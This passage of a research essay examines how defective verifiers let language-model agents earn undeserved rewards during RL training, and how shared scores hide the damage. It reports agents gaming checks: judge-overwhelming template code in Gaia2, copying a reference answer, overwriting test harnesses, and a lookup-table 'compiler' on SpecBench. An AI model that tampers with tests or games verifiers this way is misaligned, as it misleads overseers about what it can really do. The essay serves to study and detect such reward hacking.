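The audit predicts where the undeserved rewards will go, but not how much harm they'll do. In the Qwen models, training on the original tests improved scores by 1.6 points less on held-out tasks that the audit had flagged. In deepseek-coder, the difference was reversed.

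### Selection or learned exploitation

Wrong programs can earn rewards in two ways. In selection, the model already writes them and they pass the tests. In learned exploitation, the rewards train the model to produce more of them or find new ones. Zhang argues that his results fit selection.

The false positives were there from the first training steps and did not become more frequent. For 11 persistent errors, each on one task, new programs were also sampled from the untrained models. In 9 of the 11 cases, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after, among programs that passed only the original tests. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one that passed the original tests.

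But the defect did push the model towards wrong code. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs. This push produced no visible growth, which needs an explanation.

I think a likely reason is that each wrong program, like a wrong reference answer, brought reward on only one task, whereas "python" worked on every arithmetic problem and padding worked on every access policy. The model could gain from such an error only when the same task came up again, which was rare. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 attempts per training run, or 26 per task. In the AppWorld training run of Pu and colleagues, the agent made 2,880 attempts per task.

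This light training also limits what the small held-out difference can show. Both sets of models improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, the other test set. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data don't rule out, would be roughly a third of the total gain.

Zhang tested whether 400 steps were too few by training the two additional models for 800 steps with three seeds each. Again, the false positives did not increase. The result for deepseek-coder is fairly firm, but the experiment with Llama would probably not have detected a rise of four percentage points. Both runs used the same 250 tasks. Zhang limits his claims to short tasks and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and he cites evidence that reward hacking increases with task length.

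### When training exploits a defect

The results conflict only if we expect every systematic false positive to have the same effect. Three conditions account for most of the differences.

A model can learn to trigger a systematic error only if it produces answers that set the error off. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word, and training went as well as with a perfect verifier. They also tested a verifier that wrongly passed any answer within a certain range of lengths. Most ranges were hard to hit on purpose and only delayed training, but a range around the model's usual answer length did more damage.

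*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges. When the researchers had not seeded a model with the loopholes, only 5 of its 76,800 sampled responses used one. Its loophole use never rose by five percentage points, the threshold for exploitation, even though the researchers trained it against a judge chosen as a positive control.

A more capable model may trigger systematic verifier errors that a weaker one can't. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the sufficiency reward lowered performance by only 0.017 points when they started with a weakly trained version of the model Phi-3.5-mini, but by 0.087 points when the model had more supervised training beforehand.

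Reaching the blind spot must also bring more reward than doing the task honestly. In AppWorld, a run with the duplicate payment request gets the same reward as a correct run, so the reward neither encourages nor corrects the duplicate. In a variant of the "python" experiment, the trigger worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was still delayed for a long time but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error. Honest arithmetic can reach a success rate of about 90% on this task, so it eventually brings more reward than a trigger that works half the time.

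This comparison depends on how hard the task is. A shortcut that always passes gains little if honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, but if they succeed 5% of the time, it earns 20 times as much reward as they do on average. The comparison also depends on how many tasks the shortcut works on. Gupta and Joshi group Zhang's false positives with errors that the model can't exploit. I'd describe them differently, because the wrong programs did earn rewards, but each one worked on only one task.

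Whether the model then plateaus or collapses depends on how much the rewarded behaviour conflicts with the true task. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum, but citing eight features when only three matter makes its answer imprecise, and writing code that never runs replaces the arithmetic.

Verifiers without planted errors can meet all three conditions. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker looks only at the predicted labels. Trained models listed the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In another study they cite, an AI judge tended to pass answers that opened like a line of reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

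The conditions can change during training, as the model gets better at solving the task as intended or finds a new shortcut. In the logic task, the verifier reward and the true reward did not diverge until about step 250. In the study with biases planted in AI judges, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise, exploitation began after 68 to 478 steps, so a 400-step experiment could have missed the slowest cases.

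## Evidence from training on agentic tasks

Most of the experiments described so far trained models to produce a single answer or a short program. An agent takes dozens of actions before the verifier scores anything, which changes both which behaviours a defect can reward and how easily the model discovers the defect during training.

### What a long run changes

Because one score covers the whole run, training reinforces any habit that is more common in passing runs than in failing ones, whether or not it helped. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, a study of agents that work at a computer's command line, found that the two behaviours that best predicted success were checking the result before finishing and not repeating commands. The researchers then trained one agent with a small bonus for checking and another with a small penalty for repetition. Both habits changed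 as intended, but only the penalty clearly improved performance, even though checking had also predicted success.

A long run can also change far more than a test suite checks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, 101 tools and 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other content. In an example from *ARE* (2025), which introduced the software behind this phone, the user wants the family's streaming password. The agent has to ask the user's mother for it in a chat, notice that she replies by email, and forward the password to the father. A test that checks only whether the father received it would miss a second copy sent to somebody else.

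Finally, an agent can search for a way to pass. Suppose that at each turn it has a 1% chance of trying something that leads to an undeserved pass. Over a run of 50 turns, the chance of at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Across eight such runs, it is 98%, and a single rewarded run is enough for training to start reinforcing the behaviour.

In one run from *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, the agent had to reconstruct the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video. It found the reference text in a readable file but tried the task anyway. It compared its reconstruction with the reference and got a similarity of 0.368, but it needed 0.85 to pass. It then submitted the reference text and received full reward. A model that answers in one step cannot test an honest attempt first and switch to the shortcut if it fails.

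### Exploits that appeared during training

The Gaia2 verifier should be harder to fool than AppWorld's tests. It compares the agent's write actions, those that change something, with a reference list. Each tool must occur as often as in the reference, so a fourth payment request would fail. The verifier then matches the actions one by one. It requires exact agreement for fields such as the ID of an email, uses a language model to judge free text, and checks order and timing. This matching makes the verifier too strict in some cases. For example, a run that sends the right message through the Messages app fails if the reference used Chats.

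In the benchmark's search tasks, however, the agent may perform any number of read actions but should perform only one write action, sending the user the answer. This leaves the verifier almost nothing to count or match exactly, so the verdict depends on how the language model judges that answer.

When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it. In one search task, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. Instead of a name, its message contained template code with loops and conditions over the events and their attendees. The code in such messages grew more complex during training and overwhelmed the judge, which passed the runs. The researchers added a second language-model check that looks at a message's style regardless of the task, and report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward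 hacking in later experiments.

This was learned exploitation, since the agent made the trick more elaborate as training went on. The trick did not depend on the answer to any question, so it could earn rewards throughout the search tasks, whereas each wrong program in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* passed on only one task.

Froger and colleagues also tested their verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled. They compared it with a language model that judges the whole run by itself:

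| Verifier | Verdicts that agree with the labels | Passed runs that really succeeded | Successful runs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2 verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that about 31% of the 450 runs succeeded. The language model alone must therefore have passed about a third of the failed runs, and the Gaia2 verifier fewer than 1% of them. In the terms used for random errors, J is about 0.5 for the language model alone and 0.95 for the Gaia2 verifier.

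Such a test shows only how well the judge handles the kinds of run in the sample. If no labelled run contains elaborate code in a message, the judge can still score 99% even if such code overwhelms it. Froger and colleagues also altered reference solutions, much as Abrich did, making some changes that should affect the verdict and others that should not. This method finds only the problems that somebody thinks to plant. During training, the agent could produce runs that resembled neither the labelled runs nor the altered solutions.

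OpenAI reported in March 2025 that models learning to code had found exploits during training that worked across many coding environments. Such an exploit resembles a fault in a shared harness, because a model can practise it on one task and earn rewards with it on the next.

Agents can also tamper with the tests. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment on coding tasks in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model tried this, failed and gave up, but later tried again and succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually hacked in 99.9% of its runs and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models returned to hacking most readily when genuine attempts to solve the problems seldom earned a reward. In another study, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement learning alone.

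The Gaia2 and OpenAI observations show that agents exploit verifier defects during training. Researchers need a second training run with a better verifier and otherwise identical settings to measure how much harm this does. Developers can report only the exploits they notice, so their reports don't show how common exploitation is.

### Filtered and unfiltered command-line tasks

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* comes closer to such a comparison. It starts from TMax, a collection of about 15,000 synthetic command-line tasks, each with its own files and tests. GPT-5.4 read every task without running it and found a problem, such as weak tests, leaked answers or missing files, in more than 60% of them. The researchers removed these tasks, then let GPT-5.4 attempt each remaining task twice and removed those it failed both times, which left about 3,500.

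The removed tasks gave undeserved rewards in several ways. In one, the agent had to imitate a program that compares software versions. The supplied program was broken and always reported success. The tests only checked whether the agent's version gave the same results. The agent noticed this and wrote a program that always reports success. Another task required a solution written entirely in C++. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent computed the answer in Python. The tests checked that an executable C++ program existed and that the answer was right, but not that the program had produced the answer.

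Other tests rejected correct work. One task gave a formula, (1 − e⁻ˣ) × prior. For x = 2.99 and a prior of 0.7, the agent correctly reported 0.664799, but the tests expected 0.664815. In another task, the agent had to find the position of the largest value in a frequency spectrum. It found this at position 50,000, where the value was about 1,311. The tests expected position 10,000, where the value was about 322, because their author had assumed that the fundamental frequency would have the largest value.

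To see how much the filter helped, the researchers trained two models from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained on demonstrations. They trained River-8B on the 3,500 filtered tasks and the other model on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from TMax. The table gives their average scores out of 100 on four benchmarks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench-Pro | TerminalWorld | Average |
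| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| demonstrations only | 11.3 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| plus 3,500 random tasks | 18.6 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 17.7 |
| plus 3,500 filtered tasks (River-8B) | 21.8 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 |

Training on the random tasks brought 5.2 of the 6.9 points that River-8B gained, even though well over half of those tasks probably had some fault. The remaining difference of 1.7 points is uncertain because, with three seeds per model, it is only about twice its standard error, and the random tasks did slightly better on one benchmark.

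The two sets differed in more than verifier quality. The filter also removed trivial tasks, tasks with unclear instructions and tasks that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve. River-8B also trained with the repetition penalty. If the other model did not, the penalty may explain part of the gap.

River-8B also had at least two and a half times as many sound tasks to learn from, because fewer than 40% of the random tasks, or at most 1,400, would have passed the first filter. Another experiment in the same study suggests that this difference could matter. Training on about 800 filtered tasks from two subject areas raised the success rate on some 300 held-out tasks from 32.3% to 49.2%, and training on all eight areas raised it to 53.9%. Using far fewer tasks therefore reduced the gain by about a fifth, while using random tasks reduced it by about a quarter for River-8B's counterpart. The two measures are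 not directly comparable, but they leave open whether the faulty tasks taught the agent anything harmful or mostly wasted training time. Training a model only on the sound tasks in the random sample would help to separate these explanations.

The filtered set still contained defects. Claude Opus 4.8 independently reviewed 15 tasks that GPT-5.4 had judged sound and agreed on only six. The comparison is therefore between a set with more defects and one with fewer, and it may understate the effect of thorough cleaning.

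The researchers also used the TMax developers' method to train models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered tasks, which made up less than 30% of the full collection. The average gain was 106% larger than with the full collection on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The results agreed across model sizes, which strengthens the case for filtering. However, the conditions were not identical, because the scores for the full collection came from the TMax developers' own report and the new training runs used local sandboxes instead of the original hosted ones.

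### When partial credit taught agents to stop early

An earlier experiment in the same study produced a clearer gap between training reward and ability. The researchers used a different set of unfiltered command-line tasks, called TermiGen, and gave partial credit:

reward = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.5 if the run passes every test

A run that passes six of eight tests thus earns 0.375. If no run in the group solves the task, that run can still receive a positive advantage, which it could not under an all-or-nothing reward.

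When the model started from a narrow set of 13,600 demonstrations, its training reward and its scores on similar tasks rose, but its performance on other benchmarks fell. Its runs became shorter, and after reading them the researchers concluded that the agent had mainly learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished. The tests may also have been faulty, since nobody had filtered them, but the agent's early stopping suggests a fault in the rule that turned test results into a reward.

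Training on 78,000 more varied demonstrations, with the same reinforcement learning setup, improved performance on other benchmarks under both partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers suggest that a model with more skills can solve the tasks and so gains less from shortcuts. This fits the finding that hacking returned most readily when honest rewards were scarce. But it seems to conflict with the experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues, in which more supervised training increased the damage from a defective reward.

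The two results are compatible if extra skill helps an agent both to do the task honestly and to exploit the verifier. Arunkumar's model needed some skill to pad its explanations, but almost any agent can stop early, so more skill mainly made honest work more rewarding on the command-line tasks. The larger set of demonstrations was also more varied, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of variety.

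### Repairing websites before training

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* studied 500 websites that language models had generated for training agents. Before repair, the sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, contradictory records or missing buttons. Faults that made a workflow impossible were less common than faulty content but were the most likely to block a task. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. The study reports that agents trained with PPO did better on three outside benchmarks, WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++.

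This is good evidence that broken environments waste training, but weaker evidence about verifiers, because a missing order button or a CAPTCHA wall makes the agent fail without making its score wrong. Such a task can still mislead training until the network that estimates PPO's baseline learns that the task always fails. Before then, each failure lowers the probability of the sensible actions that led up to the missing button.

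Repair also nearly doubled the number of tasks from which an agent could learn to succeed, and the researchers replaced a single final score with rewards for verified steps, computed from the site's records. A gain from the full method could therefore come from more feasible tasks, denser rewards, or more accurate scoring. The experiment in which they put defects back into verified tasks gives better evidence about individual faults because it changes fewer things at once.

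### Comparisons that change the verifier itself

*VeriCUA* (2026) reports two training runs for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Both started from the same agent and used the same tasks, number of attempts and training settings. The rewards came from an AI judge that can request a further test when it needs more evidence. In one run, the judge had only instructions for this work, while in the other it had also been trained for it.

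The researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the outcomes of executable checks. The false-negative rate was 10.0% for the untrained judge and 4.6% for the trained one. The untrained judge's test requests failed to go through 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the trained judge. The trained judge's verdicts also agreed with the checks more often, by 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second, so its advantage persisted as the agents changed.

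Even here, the judges graded different runs. Each agent learned from its own judge, so the two agents could behave differently, and one agent's runs could be easier to judge than the other's. Having both judges grade the same sample of runs from each stage of training would remove this difference.

*Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, tests the effect of false positives on agents more directly. According to Abrich's one-clause summary, deliberately making half of the training verifiers too permissive reduced measured true capability by 7 points. The summary doesn't give the models, the margin of error or the starting score. It also doesn't say whether the same trick could exploit the flaws in many tasks, which would make a large difference to what the agents could learn.

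When half of the verifiers still work, performance could plausibly drop without collapsing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a perfect verifier on every second step was enough to prevent the worst failure. But in that paper, the good and bad verifiers alternated on the same kind of problem. If particular tasks always have lenient verifiers, an agent may learn to recognise those tasks and behave honestly only on the others.

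Nobody has yet reported the decisive experiment on the duplicate payment request. Abrich proposes training one agent on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, with the same amount of computing, and counting the duplicate requests each makes. Three published training methods already use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that, in the benchmark's release, includes all three dinner tasks.

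Gupta and Joshi go further in their October 2026 survey, stating that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist". Taken literally, this is too strong, because the Gaia2 incident occurred during agent training and *VeriCUA* measured verifier errors in that setting. Gupta and Joshi searched for work up to September 2026 using keywords and the reference lists of four studies, none of which was about agents, so they could easily have missed an incident in the appendix of a benchmark paper.

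The statement is easier to defend if it refers to experiments that change only the verifier's errors and then measure the agent's actual ability. The experiments with filtered command-line tasks and repaired websites don't qualify, because they also changed the tasks. The experiment with lenient verifiers appears to come closest, but so far the only evidence from it is one number in another paper's literature review.

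### Carry-over to other behaviour

Habits that an agent learns on one kind of task can appear on others. When the command-line agents trained only on debugging and system administration, their behaviour also changed in the six subject areas they had not trained on. That change helped, but habits learned from faulty tasks could presumably spread the same way.

Anthropic reported a more serious kind of carry-over in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the training did not target the broader misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment outside a company's production systems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production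 RL*. The model learned about reward hacking from its prompt in one version, and from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning began in the other. Because the models had this help in finding the hacks, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would discover them unaided.

Hacking can also pass from one model to another through training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example runs, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

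A wrong solution that passes may not have these effects if the agent didn't intend to deceive. Training reinforces the model's reasoning along with its actions. When the agent in the ticker task decides to copy the reference after its own attempt has failed, the update makes that kind of decision more likely. When an agent repeats a payment request because it isn't sure the first one went through, its reasoning contains no plan to deceive, and the reward reinforces a clumsy way of handling uncertainty. Two verifiers with the same false-positive rate could therefore have quite different effects on a model's wider behaviour.

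This is an inference from how the update works, though one result that Gupta and Joshi report is consistent with it. Researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes shortcuts from honest work and that tracked the rise of hacking during training. If models represent shortcuts distinctively, rewarding a shortcut may strengthen something more general than rewarding an honest mistake does.

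The distinction can be hard to apply to a particular run. In the Gaia2 example, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it could now count the events for each contact and find the most frequent one, which is what the user had asked for. It then sent a message containing the code that fooled the judge.

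## Why one score for both reward and evaluation hides the damage

When developers evaluate an agent with the same verifier that trained it, the evaluation counts every undeserved reward as a success. The measured success rate is then simply the verifier reward, and rearranging the earlier formula gives:

measured success = true success + share of false positives − share of false negatives

An invented example shows how they can change during training:

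| | True success | False positives | False negatives | Measured success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before training | 40% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| after training | 42% | 18% | 2% | 58% |
| change | +2 | +13 | −3 | +18 |

The measured gain is 18 points, but only 2 of them are real. Another 13 come from failed runs that the verifier passes, and 3 from successful runs that it no longer rejects. The agent may have earned those 3 points by learning which output format the verifier accepts, without getting better at the task.

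A score of 58% would look the same if true success had risen to 58% and both error rates had stayed at 5%. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to regrade some runs with a different method. Among 50 passing runs, about 16 would be false passes in the first case and about four in the second.

### The same verifiers train and test agents

Agent benchmarks are convenient for training because they already supply tasks, a sandbox and a program that scores each run. Several published methods use AppWorld for training, and Abrich reports that Vattikonda and colleagues trained models on 24 WorkArena tasks, including the four forms he audited.

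Developers usually keep some tasks out of training. Good results on these tasks show that the agent has not merely memorised the training tasks. Those results don't rule out that the agent has learned to exploit the verifier, because the held-out tasks may use the same verifier code or task template, or have tests produced by the same people and methods.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives an example with a shared grader. Models trained on LeetCode programming problems could define or modify the function that runs the tests. The researchers then gave them 353 problems not used in reinforcement learning. In one training setup, the models tampered with the test function in 90% to 99% of their answers, on easy and hard problems alike. But answers that combined tampering with a wrong solution were 30 percentage points more common on the hardest third of the problems than on the easiest third.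 A held-out score from the same grader would therefore be most inflated on the problems the models were worst at.

AppWorld keeps the three tasks of each template together, so an agent that trains on one dinner task won't be evaluated on another. But a new template can have the same kind of gap. The dinner tasks are in the training split and the song-queue tasks are in the development split, and an agent that carelessly repeats its last action would lose no points on either.

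Held-out tasks are more informative when each defect affects a single task. This was the case in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where weak tests raised reward by 8.37 points but lowered scores on held-out tasks, which used a different set of tests, by only 0.20 points.

If the held-out tasks have faulty verifiers too, an audit has to separate real successes from hacks. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) did this in a preregistered comparison of agents trained with and without repairs to their environments. The researchers left the held-out tasks unrepaired but counted only passes without hacking. The agent trained without repairs solved 9.48% of the held-out tasks, while two agents trained with repairs solved 18.96% and 19.69%. Without the audit, every successful hack would have raised the first agent's score.

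Supervised learning has a similar problem when training and test labels share mistakes, as with the annotators' habits in SNLI. However, wrong test labels can inflate accuracy only by the share of labels that are wrong. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, so a model that learned all of those mistakes would gain at most about six points. A verifier has no such fixed limit, because the agent produces the runs that the verifier grades. In the example above, false positives could in principle increase until the verifier passed every failed run.

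### Choosing checkpoints, tasks and training data

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a developer compares the agent in the example with a second one, trained with a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model. The second agent has a true success rate of 50%, with 5% false positives and 4% false negatives, so it scores 51%. The developer would choose the first agent, which scores 58%, although its true success rate is eight points lower.

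The same mistake can affect the choice of learning rates, prompts and penalties. A setting that prevents the agent from exploiting the verifier lowers the measured score, so a developer who tunes by that score will tend to reject the setting.

Many developers also filter training tasks by pass rate. This makes sense with GRPO, because the model learns nothing from tasks it never passes. But suppose 1,000 tasks are too hard for the model, and 100 of them have a verifier gap that lets some runs pass without solving the task. The filter removes the 900 sound tasks and keeps the 100 faulty ones, because they seem suitably difficult. It also removes tasks whose tests reject every correct solution, so it reduces that defect while increasing the proportion of tasks with verifier gaps.

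The score can also determine which runs a model learns to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 5,016 rewarded runs from SWE-smith, a public training set for coding agents, and found wrong fixes in at least 324 (6.5%). He also found nine wrong fixes among 384 runs (2.3%) sampled from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work from the same code change, so a patch that ignored the reported problem earned full reward. Language models made all of these judgments, without human labels.

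How accurate a verifier must be for each use depends on where the runs it scores come from. *No Free Checker*, the September 2026 survey of robot verifiers, distinguishes runs produced without regard to the score from runs found by searching for high scores. According to the survey, good average accuracy is enough for selecting training data from a fixed collection, or for ranking policies that never had access to the score. A training reward must meet a stricter standard, because one rare kind of wrongly scored run can make it unusable if training can find it. The same applies to a verifier that decides at run time whether a robot may carry out an action.

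This distinction depends on where the candidates came from, so the same use of a verifier can fall on either side. Ranking robots tests the verifier on ordinary candidates if engineers built them without it, but not if they are checkpoints of a robot that trained on it, because that training has already searched for runs that the verifier scores highly. Fine-tuning changes in the same way when developers repeat it, since the first round selects from existing runs and the next selects from runs by a model already trained on runs the verifier scored highly.

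For the same reason, a verifier's accuracy measured before training may not hold afterwards. Even without any training, one verifier cited in the survey differed in accuracy by eight points between recorded videos and model-generated videos of the same tasks.

### Visible and hidden tests

Hidden tests can show how far a score has moved away from ability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run the visible tests, which each checked one feature, as often as their budget allowed. The hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification required such combinations, so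 a complete solution would pass both sets.

In the study, a search program had the agent write one version of the software after another, without training any models. Two of the three search methods used the visible score to decide which version to develop further or keep.

Nearly all agents ended with almost perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two. For Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points with all three search methods. More search did not reliably close the gaps, and the largest ones often grew.

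In one task, the agent Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. The search produced two very different versions:

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| a lookup table of 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

For the second version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs. The resulting "compiler" recognised each program and returned its stored output. The search method chose this version over the genuine compiler because it had a higher visible score. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its training score makes the same kind of choice.

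The visible score overstated what the software could do, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. The genuine compiler also had a ten-point gap, presumably because combined features are harder to get right. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Making some tests of combined features visible reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to nine, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others.

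The largest gaps were on tasks with the longest reference solutions. No gap exceeded 21 points when the solution was under 10,000 lines, but the largest reached 100 points when it was over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gaps rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### Inflated scores on SWE-bench

Rajan tried to measure how much weak tests raise published scores on SWE-bench Verified. He first asked a language model to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the official fix. His sample contained 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The first version of his paper reported such patches on 14 tasks, but on three of these only the correct fix had passed. That leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the sample.

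Even this rate depends on how a hack is defined and which model attempts it. A human reader judged the patches to be hacks on eight of the 49 tasks. If a patch counts as a hack only when it misbehaves on an input that the problem report describes, the rate drops to 8.2%. The rate was considerably higher for the newer model Claude Sonnet 5.5, which hacked 28 tasks in its first attempt, but Rajan had shown it part of the correct patch. Without that help, its rate was 32%.

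He also examined R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks built for training. In the first version of the paper, four of the 16 tasks he could test accepted a wrong patch. He hadn't kept those patches, so he couldn't check them later as he did for SWE-bench.

Rajan then looked at 134 models submitted to SWE-bench Verified. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked, their solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty, and 130 of the 134 models did better on the hacked tasks. Most of this difference arises because the comparison separates tasks that models can pass from tasks that they can't, so it isn't strong evidence of inflated scores. Sonnet 5.5 got a patch of any kind past the tests on only 32 tasks, including all 28 that it hacked, and comparing those 32 with the rest gives almost the same difference, 27.1 points.

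When he combined three attempts by Sonnet 5.5 and compared the hacked tasks with equally passable ones, weak tests still seemed to raise scores. He calls this evidence "real but modest". His original headline figure, a difference of 14.1 points, did not hold up, because randomly chosen tasks produced a difference that large 8% of the time.

Checking the submitted patches gives more direct evidence. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies. In a manual analysis of 251 patches by one agent, 12.75% were wrong but had passed. In a study of three systems, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. The highest estimate for SWE-bench Verified comes from *SWE-ABS* (2026), in which Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for half of the benchmark's tasks. These tests rejected 19.78% of the 30 leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests.

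Some of the rejected patches may be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that on 53 of the 500 tasks, the stronger tests at first depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but inspecting the tests can't guarantee that they accept every correct patch.

Models may exploit a weak test less often than an attacker can. On DeepSWE 1.1, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan found hacks for nine of 112 tasks. When he examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, he confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. This is a minimum, because he counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed. TestJack, another audit he cites, used different models and a different rule, and rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE. The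 estimates are so far apart that the amount of score inflation on that benchmark is essentially unknown.

### Does a shared score still rank models fairly?

A developer might accept that a score is too high and still use it to compare models. This works if the verifier makes errors at the same rates for all of them. Suppose it passes 10% of every model's failed runs and rejects 20% of the successful ones. A model that truly succeeds in 50% of its runs will score 45%, and one that succeeds in 40% will score 38%. The difference shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better model still comes first.

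Now suppose the weaker model trains against the verifier until 25% of its failed runs pass. Its score rises to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%, which is higher than the better model's score, even though it completes no more tasks than before.

Error rates can also differ between models that never trained on the tests. In *SpecBench*, scores on the visible tests were nearly equal, but the weaker models failed more of the hidden tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) warns that weak tests can lead to wrong conclusions about what coding tools can do.

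The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that modest differences in error rates are enough to change a ranking. Under their stronger tests, the top agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. It lost 21% of its passes, hardly more than the average of about 20% for all the patches they tested, but the leading agents' scores were so close that small differences could change their order. The new order can't be used to determine whether those differences came from training, from the agents' abilities or from mistakes in the stronger tests.

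There is little evidence on whether training against tests gives an agent an unfair advantage on SWE-bench. Rajan looked at one agent, also called DeepSWE, that had trained on R2E-Gym. It solved 43% of the 14 tasks he had flagged as hackable, three of them wrongly, and 29% of the others. With so few tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Stronger evidence comes from controlled experiments such as those on arithmetic, where training raised the false-positive rate to almost 100%.

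A verifier's ranking of models is most trustworthy when none of them has trained against that verifier and their scores are far apart. Comparing one model before and after such training is much harder to trust, because only the later version has been trained on the verifier's mistakes.

Developers also need to know more than how the models rank. OpenAI, for instance, uses capability measurements in decisions about deployment and safety. If such a decision depends on whether a model can do a certain kind of work, a score that is wrong by 16 points could lead to the wrong decision even if the ranking is correct.

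### What makes an evaluation independent

An independent evaluation can make mistakes, as long as they differ from the training verifier's. If a second evaluator in the opening example rejected four out of five of the false positives and made no other errors, it would measure 41% before training and 45.6% after. The apparent gain would be 4.6 points instead of 18, much closer to the true gain of two.

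The evaluator therefore has to examine evidence that the known or suspected defect can't affect in the same way. A second program that also stored the payment requests in a dictionary would miss the fourth request, just as AppWorld's tests do. The change counters that Abrich read reveal it, even though they belong to the same database that the verifier uses, so independent evidence doesn't always require a separate source of data.

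*No Free Checker* proposes scoring the first and last checkpoints with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the model never trained against. Dividing the panel's gain by the training verifier's gain shows how much of the improvement carries over. In the opening example, a faultless panel would give 2 / 18 = 0.11. The survey also recommends reporting the share of passing runs that the panel rejects, which in the example would be 18 / 58, or 31%, after training. It cites work on language models in which a panel did not confirm the gains from training against a weak verifier, and the discrepancy grew as training continued. Few such measurements exist in robotics. If every verifier on the panel ignores extra payment requests, the panel would confirm a gain based on them.

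A different author should also write the evaluator, because someone who misreads the task is likely to build the same misreading into both sets of tests. Tests generated from the reference solution have a similar weakness, since they can enforce one programmer's choices that the task doesn't require. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends checking that stronger tests reject wrong patches and still accept valid alternatives.

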